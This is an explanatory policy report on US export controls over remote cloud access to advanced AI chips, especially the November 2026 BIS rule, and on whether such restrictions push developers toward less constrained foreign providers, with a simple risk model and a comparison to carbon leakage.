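# Whether restricting access to compute drives AI development toward less constrained foreign providers

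## What does restricting access to compute mean, and what do the rules now cover?

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training is the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its abilities from data, and inference is running the finished model for users. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips for both. Since October 2022, the United States government has used its export laws to control who may buy these chips, and since 19 November 2026 it has also controlled, within limits, who may rent them in data centres abroad. Critics argue that customers shut out by such controls turn to foreign providers with fewer safety constraints, and that American companies lose the business. Testing that argument requires knowing what the rules forbid, because they allow much more than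 the word "restriction" suggests.

### Buying chips and renting them

A developer can buy chips and install them in its own building, or rent them over the internet. Rented processing power is called cloud compute or, in legal texts, infrastructure as a service. The customer loads its software and data onto the provider's machines and pays for the capacity it reserves, but never takes possession of the chips. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

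A company that rents chips can be in a different country from both the chips and their owner. For example, an engineer in Shanghai can run a training job on American chips that a Singaporean company owns in a Malaysian data centre. Trade lawyers call this remote access. Nothing passes through Chinese customs, so a government that wants to know about the arrangement depends largely on the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice from banking in which a company verifies who its customers are and who owns them.

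American law long treated such a rental as a service rather than an export. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States or later change hands abroad. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside those regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS gave those opinions years before anyone trained a large language model on rented chips, but companies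 kept relying on them.

### From chip sales to remote access, 2022 to 2026

The controls of October 2022 required a licence to send advanced chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them, with the stated aim of making it harder for China to modernise its military. The revision kept the China-wide licence requirement (National Law Review, 2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This covered sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

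The 2023 text did not mention renting. According to a later article in the National Law Review (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighboring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers. The article says some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but suggests there was little reason to smuggle them when renting looked lawful.

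In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The proposal did not include a general ban on serving anyone. The AI Diffusion Rule followed a year later. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make up a model). Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, under a new administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

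The Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters test into a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that section, exporters could not tell whether the old duty still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the duty predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. The same guidance told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

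Rules on direct sales, meanwhile, had loosened. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January allowed case-by-case licensing for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the older H100 and more memory. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

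Three days earlier, on 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers over these exports, to add express authority to control foreign adversaries' use of American technology through the cloud. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had some support in both parties but had not become law. Congress often attaches measures of this kind to the annual defence bill, which it tends to pass in December. The Act will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes as part of that bill or in a separate Senate vote.

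BIS did not wait.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day of its publication. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027, and the text may still change. In its press release BIS (2026) gave the purpose as stopping companies from getting round the existing chip controls through data centres in third countries. The release also describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for one agency to announce about its own regulation; WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split. (The official texts use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.)

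Formally, the rule still regulates hardware. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers from the United States, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the hardware is going to a data center that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of compute. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS judges applications case by case, so these transactions are not banned outright, but the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

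The duty also applies to data centre operators who have bought nothing new. A change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within the country, even if the chips don't move. An operator in Thailand that later signed up a large Chinese tenant would therefore need its own licence before giving the tenant access. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that anyone who ships covered hardware without a licence must now warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

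#### The threshold

The set amount is 12,000,000 of aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP, the measure of chip power in the export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure shows how many H100s a provider may rent out before the rule bites:

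12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The rounder rating of 15,800 gives about 760. Newer chips use up the allowance faster, as the National Law Review's conversions show.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. Five racks fit in a single room, and a developer would need many times that number to train a leading model. A small company fine-tuning a model, or a university group, could stay below the threshold.

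The threshold applies to the compute that restricted companies receive, regardless of the data center's size. A provider with 50,000 H100s is well under it if its one Chinese customer uses 200 of them. Providers cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites, however, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which are separate facilities networked to share work and data as one pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

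It is not entirely clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule's scope and limits by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, raises this question. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one provider. Each uses about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but if their use is counted together, the total is 15.8 million and the provider needs a licence. The rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which favours the stricter, combined reading, and a cautious provider will presumably follow that reading until BIS clarifies the rule. The answer could determine whether any provider will serve small Chinese customers.

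#### Which customers it covers

A customer falls under the rule if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country listed in the regulations' "Country Group D:5", which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The regulations treat Hong Kong as part of China. A company incorporated in Singapore is restricted if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing. AnJie Broad points out that a Chinese founder, Chinese employees or a Chinese minority shareholder do not by themselves bring a company under the rule.

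The due diligence that BIS expects goes beyond this simple version of the rule. Providers have to find out whether any customer is under direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads this as stretching the idea of an ultimate parent to include control, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarises the rule as if ownership or control by someone in China were enough. A start-up that has moved its headquarters out of China but kept Chinese investors with special voting rights could get different answers from two law firms about whether the rule covers it.

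The rule also covers middlemen. If a Malaysian company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, or to provide that company with a model, BIS treats the compute as being "for" the Chinese company.

BIS relies on sellers to enforce these rules. A company that supplies chips or servers to a foreign data centre must obtain the data centre's own KYC information and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have known of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that does not ask its customers about their shareholders therefore risks losing its next delivery of chips. This burden falls on every foreign data centre that wants the hardware, including those with no Chinese customers.

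The only exception based on purpose is for compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. This compute needs no licence, but the provider has to report the customer's name, the amount of compute and the checks it has made. The software must do nothing else, and it doesn't qualify if it generates text, images, video or code. On paper, Chinese retailers and social media companies can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips abroad to run their recommender systems. But providers will find it harder to make sure that a tenant with thousands of chips never trains a language model on them, and they will have to rely heavily on the tenant's own assurances.

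#### Five countries and the exemption for American buyers

Separately, the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up with prohibited users. This applies regardless of how much compute a data centre rents out or to whom. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies, but the rule's own summary does not mention this requirement.

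Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. The reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to another alert in the National Law Review (2026). An American hyperscaler can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia while a Malaysian neocloud has to wait for a licence. But WilmerHale stresses that the remote-access control has no exemption for data centres that American companies run abroad, so the same hyperscaler needs a licence before it rents 758 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer. This both supports and weakens the commercial side of the displacement argument, because American providers lose the same Chinese tenants as everyone else but gain an advantage over local rivals in supplying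 the rest of the region.

(The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own advanced chips manufactured at foreign foundries, which bears on China's supply of substitutes and not on renting.)

#### The deadline for existing providers

The rule has been in force since 19 November, although some press reports have given the impression that all of it starts after 90 days. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to restricted companies before that date and wish to continue have a 90-day grace period, which ends on 17 February 2027. Lin (2026) reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS confirmed this deadline in guidance of 1 December and repeated that it would review requests case by case. AnJie Broad warns its clients that the operator must hold the licence by then and that a pending application is not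 enough. Hardware already on its way on 19 November may travel under the old rules if it arrives by 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

Until mid-February, then, a Chinese company may still be training on chips abroad without anyone breaking the new rule. Some customers have not yet lost any access, which limits what evidence from the last weeks of 2026 can show about how customers respond.

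### What lawyers dispute

The most basic doubt is whether BIS had the power to make the rule. In its favour, BIS has long attached conditions to the use of exported goods, and the regulations already treat a change of end use abroad as a transfer. Wiley accepts that the rule does not, on its face, entirely overturn the old position on cloud services, though it narrows it considerably. WilmerHale is more sceptical. In its view, BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service that non-American companies provide, and BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed changing. That request counts against BIS but is hardly decisive, because agencies often ask for explicit powers to avoid lawsuits over implied ones.

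The February deadline seems to have the weakest legal basis. A data centre that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2024 has neither moved its chips nor changed their use since the rule came into force. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition a licence would lift for such an operator, or define "significant" compute for this purpose, though BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. The only penalty stated in the rule is that the operator will "face future export restrictions". AnJie Broad thinks fines and a place on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, are also possible. In practice, the threat to future supply may be enough to make operators comply, because a data centre that can never buy another American chip will not stay commercially viable for long, however a court might eventually rule on the chips it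 already has.

BIS has also claimed that many of these rentals were unlawful all along. It argues in the preamble to the rule that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including when that company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its compute. It adds that companies in breach should report themselves. The National Law Review somewhat mockingly treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

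The two tests cover different arrangements. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the developer is not the main user, so the older control, as BIS now reads it, does not apply. The new rule does apply, because 3,000 H100s come to 47.5 million TPP, which is above its threshold. A site with 500 H100s, all for one Chinese tenant, is below that threshold at 7.9 million TPP, but on BIS's reading, whoever exported the chips for that tenant after November 2023 needed a licence.

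BIS's earlier statements give little support to its current view that some of the large rentals before November 2026 were unlawful. It said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, its 2023 wording did not mention remote users, and as late as May 2026 it told bona fide operators that they need not stop if their activities were otherwise lawful. Jones Day describes the new rule as addressing a "gap" that had allowed foreign users in, and most of the trade seems to have understood the earlier rules the same way. It is safest to say that the parties to those rentals had good reason to think them lawful. This affects how to interpret Chinese developers' earlier behaviour, because renting openly under apparent permission is different from smuggling.

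It is clearer that the rule does not restrict renting compute from data centres inside the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The National Law Review also concludes that the text does not cover compute rented from a facility in the United States, and the preamble refers to data centres outside the country. Under this rule, a Chinese developer that loses its capacity in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia, although other controls may prevent this and an American provider may well prefer not to take the customer.

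## What does the displacement argument claim?

A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has other places to go besides Virginia. It could rent from a Chinese cloud company, or give up training its own model and build on somebody else's. The displacement argument holds that such moves increase the danger the restriction was meant to reduce. Its supporters seldom state it in full, and most of them assert one or two steps and take the others for granted. Written out, it needs five claims:

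1. **Customers lose access.** The restriction takes away compute that they were using or would have used.
2. **Adequate substitutes exist.** Some other provider has enough chips, and they are good enough for the work.
3. **Customers switch instead of using less.** They accept the cost of moving rather than training smaller models or dropping the project.
4. **The new providers impose fewer safety constraints.** They check identities less carefully, say, or no government is able and willing to make them cut off a dangerous customer.
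5. **The resulting harm exceeds the benefit of denial.** Some customers will find no replacement, and whatever danger their work posed falls away. The extra danger from the others has to outweigh that.

The displacement argument claims that customers will lose access to compute under the restriction and switch to foreign providers that are less constrained. It fails if any part of this claim is false. For example, the restriction has no effect if customers keep their access, and it works as intended if they lose access and find no substitute.

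Critics often combine the displacement argument with the commercial complaint that restrictions reduce American providers' sales, but the commercial complaint assumes much less. An American provider loses revenue when a customer leaves, whether the customer switches to Huawei or buys from no one. Lost sales are therefore not evidence that anyone has moved to a less constrained provider.

### Who makes the argument

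The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made the commercial case in its April 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. Its members earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, so it has an obvious interest. The association objected to the cap on chips for middle-tier countries, which was 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, the same for India as for Luxembourg. It predicted that foreign customers would choose other suppliers "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure than U.S. technology". "Secure" here describes the technology, and the operator of a well-protected data centre does not necessarily turn dangerous customers away. As evidence, the association cited press reports that Alibaba and Huawei were expanding their cloud businesses abroad. Those reports show that Chinese companies want the customers, but not that American rules were sending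 customers to them.

However, the association did propose a useful test when it asked the government to verify whether foreign products of comparable quality exist in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective. This would test the claim about substitutes, on which the association's own prediction depends.

Critics had made a similar prediction about the know-your-customer proposal of January 2024. Blue and Shankar (2024), in *Cloud Wars*, feared that foreign companies and governments would see the checks as preparation for cutting them off later, and would start working with providers from China and elsewhere. They compared this to Russia and China building alternatives to SWIFT, the international payments network, in response to sanctions. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy XDesign said in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* that customers would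 end up paying for the monitoring, and some might move to data centres outside the United States. Neither article names a customer who had left. Both also differ from the claim about lost access, because the customers they describe leave over cost or fear while they can still use the service.

In another version of the argument, the data centre switches chip suppliers and its customers may stay with it. Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (May 2026) attributes this view to "some analysts". BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, so cloud providers would have to vet users themselves. Their costs would rise and their revenue would fall, and foreign-owned data centres might then buy Chinese chips that come without this requirement. Trade analysts call the removal of American parts "design-out". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*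 (2025) cites a paper by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch for the view that Chinese design-out could weaken export controls as a long-term barrier.

Tan is fairly calm about the near-term risk, since data centres in third countries make up a smaller share of new construction than American ones, and Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. He is concerned about later years because analysts expect the Southeast Asian market for co-location, in which operators lease space, power and cooling to other companies for their servers, to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If the region abandoned American chips, it might also abandon American technical standards and rules on data.

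Gomes (2026) centres his version of the argument on safety in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, although his main subject is restrictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. He argues that when governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, activity moves from places where somebody can partly audit it to places with minimal oversight. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey by the research company Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Smuggling shows that buyers evade controls, not that they move to laxer providers, and an employee using a prohibited chatbot has little in common with a company relocating a training run. Gomes also thinks displacement depends partly on what governments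 offer alongside the restriction. If they offered monitored cloud services with subsidised access, he thinks more of the activity would stay where auditors can see it.

### Who rejects it

Supporters of the controls generally accept that blocked customers look for another way to get compute. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). He has called cloud rentals the "weakest link". In 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, asked what good it did to deny China chips if Chinese developers could use American clouds.

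Critics and supporters start from the same behaviour, but critics conclude that the controls fail and supporters conclude that they should cover the next route too. Who is right depends on whether customers eventually run out of routes, and supporters have some reason to think they will. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia's supply in the short term because Huawei was at least one to two generations behind. He also thought the cost of moving data, retraining staff and rebuilding software would keep many customers with American providers, though he warned that China may narrow the gap in the longer run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asks why the states that produce advanced chips would sell them to a "compute haven" that undercut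 their own security and regulation, but it accepts that controls encourage smuggling, home-grown chips and methods that need less compute.

Other supporters stress the claim about lost access. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank fellow who welcomes the November 2026 rule, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that everything would depend on enforcement. Tan lists ways round such a rule, including splitting a training run across several data centres and hiding a customer's ownership behind shell companies. If these work well, few customers will need to move to a Chinese provider, but the government won't have denied much access either.

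Nvidia says that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. According to Tan, supporters of cloud controls reply that this access also helps Chinese developers catch up sooner and take American developers' customers. Nvidia is speaking for the American chip industry, while the supporters are speaking for American model developers.

### Who moves, and where they go

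Much of the disagreement comes from treating all customers alike. The targeted companies are those the rules are meant to exclude, mainly Chinese developers. Bystanders abroad are customers whom the rules do not target but who may leave because of the cost or uncertainty. A Malaysian neocloud that now waits for a licence to buy Nvidia chips is a bystander, even if it has never had a Chinese tenant. Garcia Herrero (2026) points out in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, so this group could be large.

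Restrictions on models can affect bystanders even more abruptly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July 2026, but allied governments and European banks, which were not the intended targets, had learned that their access could stop.

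The remaining group is domestic customers. The November rule does not restrict American companies' use of American data centres, so it gives them no direct reason to leave. A limit on training runs inside the United States would be different because it would apply directly to domestic developers.

The argument also runs together three destinations, which leave the US government with very different amounts of influence.

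| Destination | Chips in use | Influence the United States keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds in third countries | American | Operators need American chips to expand |
| Chinese clouds | Chinese | Little, beyond limits on chip manufacture |
| Chinese models | Whatever the user has, often American | Little over a model that users have already downloaded |

A customer who moves to a third-country cloud may not be moving to a less constrained provider. Harithas expected Australia to benefit most from the Diffusion Rule in the Asia-Pacific region, as demand shifted from Malaysia to Australia. American hyperscalers would also have gained, because data centres that could not get chips quickly enough would have leased their space to companies that could. A customer who left a Malaysian neocloud for Microsoft would count as displaced, but hardly toward the less constrained providers that concern critics.

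Customers can adopt a Chinese model without renting anything from a Chinese company. If they download an open-weight model and run it on Nvidia chips in Ohio, the American chip maker keeps its sale and only the American model developer loses. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that limits on compute, and doubts about future access to proprietary models, may have raised the value of models that users can run themselves. Price is an obvious rival explanation. Export controls had not restricted American businesses' access to chips or models, but Charu Chanana of Saxo, a Danish bank, told The Straits Times that they use Chinese models too, and described these models as cheaper (*New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*).

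### A simple model

The argument's claims can be combined arithmetically using four quantities. D is the number of units of compute that a restriction denies to targeted customers. The substitution rate, s, is the share of D that those customers replace elsewhere. The relative risk, k, is the risk per unit of compute at the new provider divided by the risk per unit at the old one. B is the compute used by bystanders who leave.

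Set the risk of each unit at the old provider to 1. The targeted customers' compute then carries a risk of D before the restriction. Afterwards they have sD units, each with a risk of k, for a total of skD. The bystanders replace everything they had, so their risk goes from B to kB. Subtracting the old totals from the new ones gives:

Change in risk = D(sk − 1) + B(k − 1)

Without bystanders, the control backfires only if k is greater than 1/s. If targeted customers replace 30 percent of what they lose, the new providers must be more than 3.3 times as risky per unit for total risk to rise. If the customers replace 90 percent, just over 1.1 times as risky is enough.

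If D = 100, s = 0.3 and k = 2 (values invented for illustration), the targeted customers contribute 100 × (0.6 − 1) = −40, and every bystander unit that leaves adds 1.

| Bystander units that leave (B) | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | −40 |
| 20 | −20 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 50 | +10 |

Each unit of compute denied to a targeted customer lowers total risk by only 0.4, because the customer replaces some of it with compute that carries double the risk. One unit that leaves with a bystander offsets the reduction from two and a half denied units. A narrow rule could therefore reduce risk where a broad rule with the same target would increase it.

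In the model, a bystander's compute is as dangerous as a targeted customer's, which favors the critics. A Brazilian retailer forecasting its stock presumably poses less risk than a developer training a leading model. If bystander units carried a tenth of the risk, 50 of them would add 5 instead of 50, and the total would be −35.

In another respect, the calculation may overstate the benefit of the controls, because its single value of k is an average over all destinations. Suppose that targeted customers replace 20 of their 100 lost units in third-country clouds, at the same risk as before, and 10 in Chinese clouds, at four times the risk. The average is still 2 and the change is still −40. Now suppose the government closes the third-country clouds to these customers. If they don't replace those 20 units, the remaining risk is 10 × 4 = 40 and the change improves to −60. If they move all 20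 to Chinese clouds, the remaining risk is 30 × 4 = 120 and the change becomes +20. The November 2026 rule closes much of the third-country route, so its effect depends heavily on whether Chinese clouds have room for the customers who used that route.

People can also agree on every number and still disagree about a rule. A government that wants to deny capability to a rival cares how much compute the rival ends up with, and cares little who supplies it. In effect it sets k at 1, which removes the bystander term. The result in the worked case is then −70 however many bystanders leave, and this government would call the rule a success. BIS presents the November rule in roughly these terms. A government concerned with safety also counts k, and with 50 bystander units its result is +10, so it would want to repeal the rule.

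### The comparison with carbon leakage

Climate policy has a version of the same problem. When a country taxes or caps emissions, some production may move to countries that don't, raising emissions there. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home. Suppose a carbon tax stops domestic mills from making 100 tonnes of steel, and foreign mills make 30 of those tonnes with twice the emissions per tonne. Leakage is then 0.3 × 2, or 60 percent. This is the product sk in the model above, and the condition for backfiring is the same. The tax raises global emissions once leakage passes 100 percent.

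The comparison with carbon emissions is close enough to be useful, but it fails in at least three ways. Economists can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide from different countries because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. The danger of a thousand H100s, however, depends on who is using them and what for, and nobody can measure k directly.

Compute restrictions also differ from limits on carbon emissions in how much delay matters. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival may value a year's delay very highly, even if the rival eventually replaces all the lost compute. Delaying a tonne of carbon dioxide by a year achieves little because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

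The supply of substitutes is also much tighter for advanced chips than for steel. Many countries can build steel mills, but only a few states control the production of advanced chips, and the most important of them already take part in the American controls. Displacement therefore faces a physical limit that is rare in climate policy. The limit would loosen if China learned to make enough good chips, and the controls give it a strong reason to try.

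## Do foreign providers impose fewer safety constraints?

In the model above, k is the risk of a unit of compute at the new provider relative to the old one. Moving raises that risk only if the customer leaves some constraint behind. Three parties can impose such constraints. The company that rents out the chips can refuse customers or monitor what they do. The government of the country where the data centre is located can require that company to do so. The AI developer can test its models and train them to refuse dangerous requests, either by choice or because its home government requires it.

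The companies that house, operate and use AI chips may know little about one another. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* describes a site in the Malaysian state of Johor where YTL, a local conglomerate, supplies space, power, cooling and connections. The New York Times reported that another company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips there on behalf of Alibaba. YTL says reports of its data centres helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers are "completely untrue". If the New York Times is right, YTL would have seen little of what the chips were computing, and Alibaba alone would have decided how to test any model it trained on them.

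### What the companies that rent out chips check

Large American cloud providers are less constrained than the displacement argument assumes. In spring 2026 they still had no binding duty to verify their customers or to tell the government who those customers were, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The article says providers probably collect some information from their largest customers, but calls this "informal awareness". It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS). The public learned of this only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

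Under their contracts, the providers interfere little with customers. AWS promises in its customer agreement not to access or use a customer's content except to run the service or comply with the law, though its service terms let it ask for information to check that the customer is keeping to the agreement. In its acceptable-use policy, Google (2025) forbids illegal activity on its cloud, including terrorism and violence that can cause death or serious harm. Such a ban works only if somebody notices the breach, and Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their users' workloads, although they have the technical means to do so.

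They could learn a good deal without reading anyone's data. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan pointed out to the US government that providers already track each customer's compute in order to bill for it (Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum:

Compute used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

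A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 1,000 chips). After five months at this rate, the customer would pass 10²⁵, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that providers can also tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference from non-confidential data, most of which they already have.

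Such records cannot show whether the model will help someone make a weapon. To find out, a provider would have to look at the content of the work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) casts doubt on whether this is practical for customers who rent bare hardware to run their own models. It might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it, and even then, according to the paper, monitoring on the necessary scale might not be legally and commercially viable. Customers who leave AWS are therefore rarely leaving a provider that was checking the safety of their models.

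Neoclouds are not obviously laxer or stricter than hyperscalers, and an American headquarters does not reliably show whom they will serve. The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes* reports that PaleBlueDot AI, a US-based neocloud, took out a $255 million loan for advanced chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use. The main check on many neoclouds has come from their chip supplier. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to share some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). That cap is just below the 50 percent test that BIS now reads into the 2023 rule, but much looser than the November 2026 threshold. Under Nvidia's cap, a partner with 2,000 H100s could rent 980 of them to Chinese customers, while BIS now requires a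 licence above 758.

Governments in the host countries have asked for even less. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those who only lease out space may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

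The Malaysian government now plans to make data centres disclose more, but only about chips under US export controls. If an operator in Johor replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, it would avoid both the new disclosure rules and the American licence requirement. This gives some support to the critics, since outsiders would find it harder to identify the data centre's customers.

Checks on operators that stay with American chips have quickly become stricter. Besides the ownership checks under the November rule, these operators now face questions from their banks. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the three big Singaporean lenders have pressed data centre clients, particularly neoclouds, to say who uses their chips, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. The Business Times reports that a proposed loan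 to GMI Cloud for chips in Thailand that would serve Tencent would fall due immediately if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list.

Some foreign providers may already face stricter requirements than American ones to check who their customers are. A Malaysian neocloud that wants more Nvidia chips now has to investigate its customers' shareholders, while a data centre in Virginia has no equivalent duty under the November rule. These checks do not cover what a customer's model can do or how well the customer has tested it.

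Chinese cloud providers also check their customers' identities, but they do so for the Chinese government. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide network access or publishing services to obtain their users' real names and to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. A customer who moves to a Chinese cloud is therefore hardly anonymous. But a Chinese provider has no reason to refuse a Chinese developer because the US government considers that developer dangerous, and it will not send its customer records to BIS.

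### What Chinese, European and American law requires

China began regulating AI services before the United States or Europe had comparable rules in force, mainly out of concern about what those services might show the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. If a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

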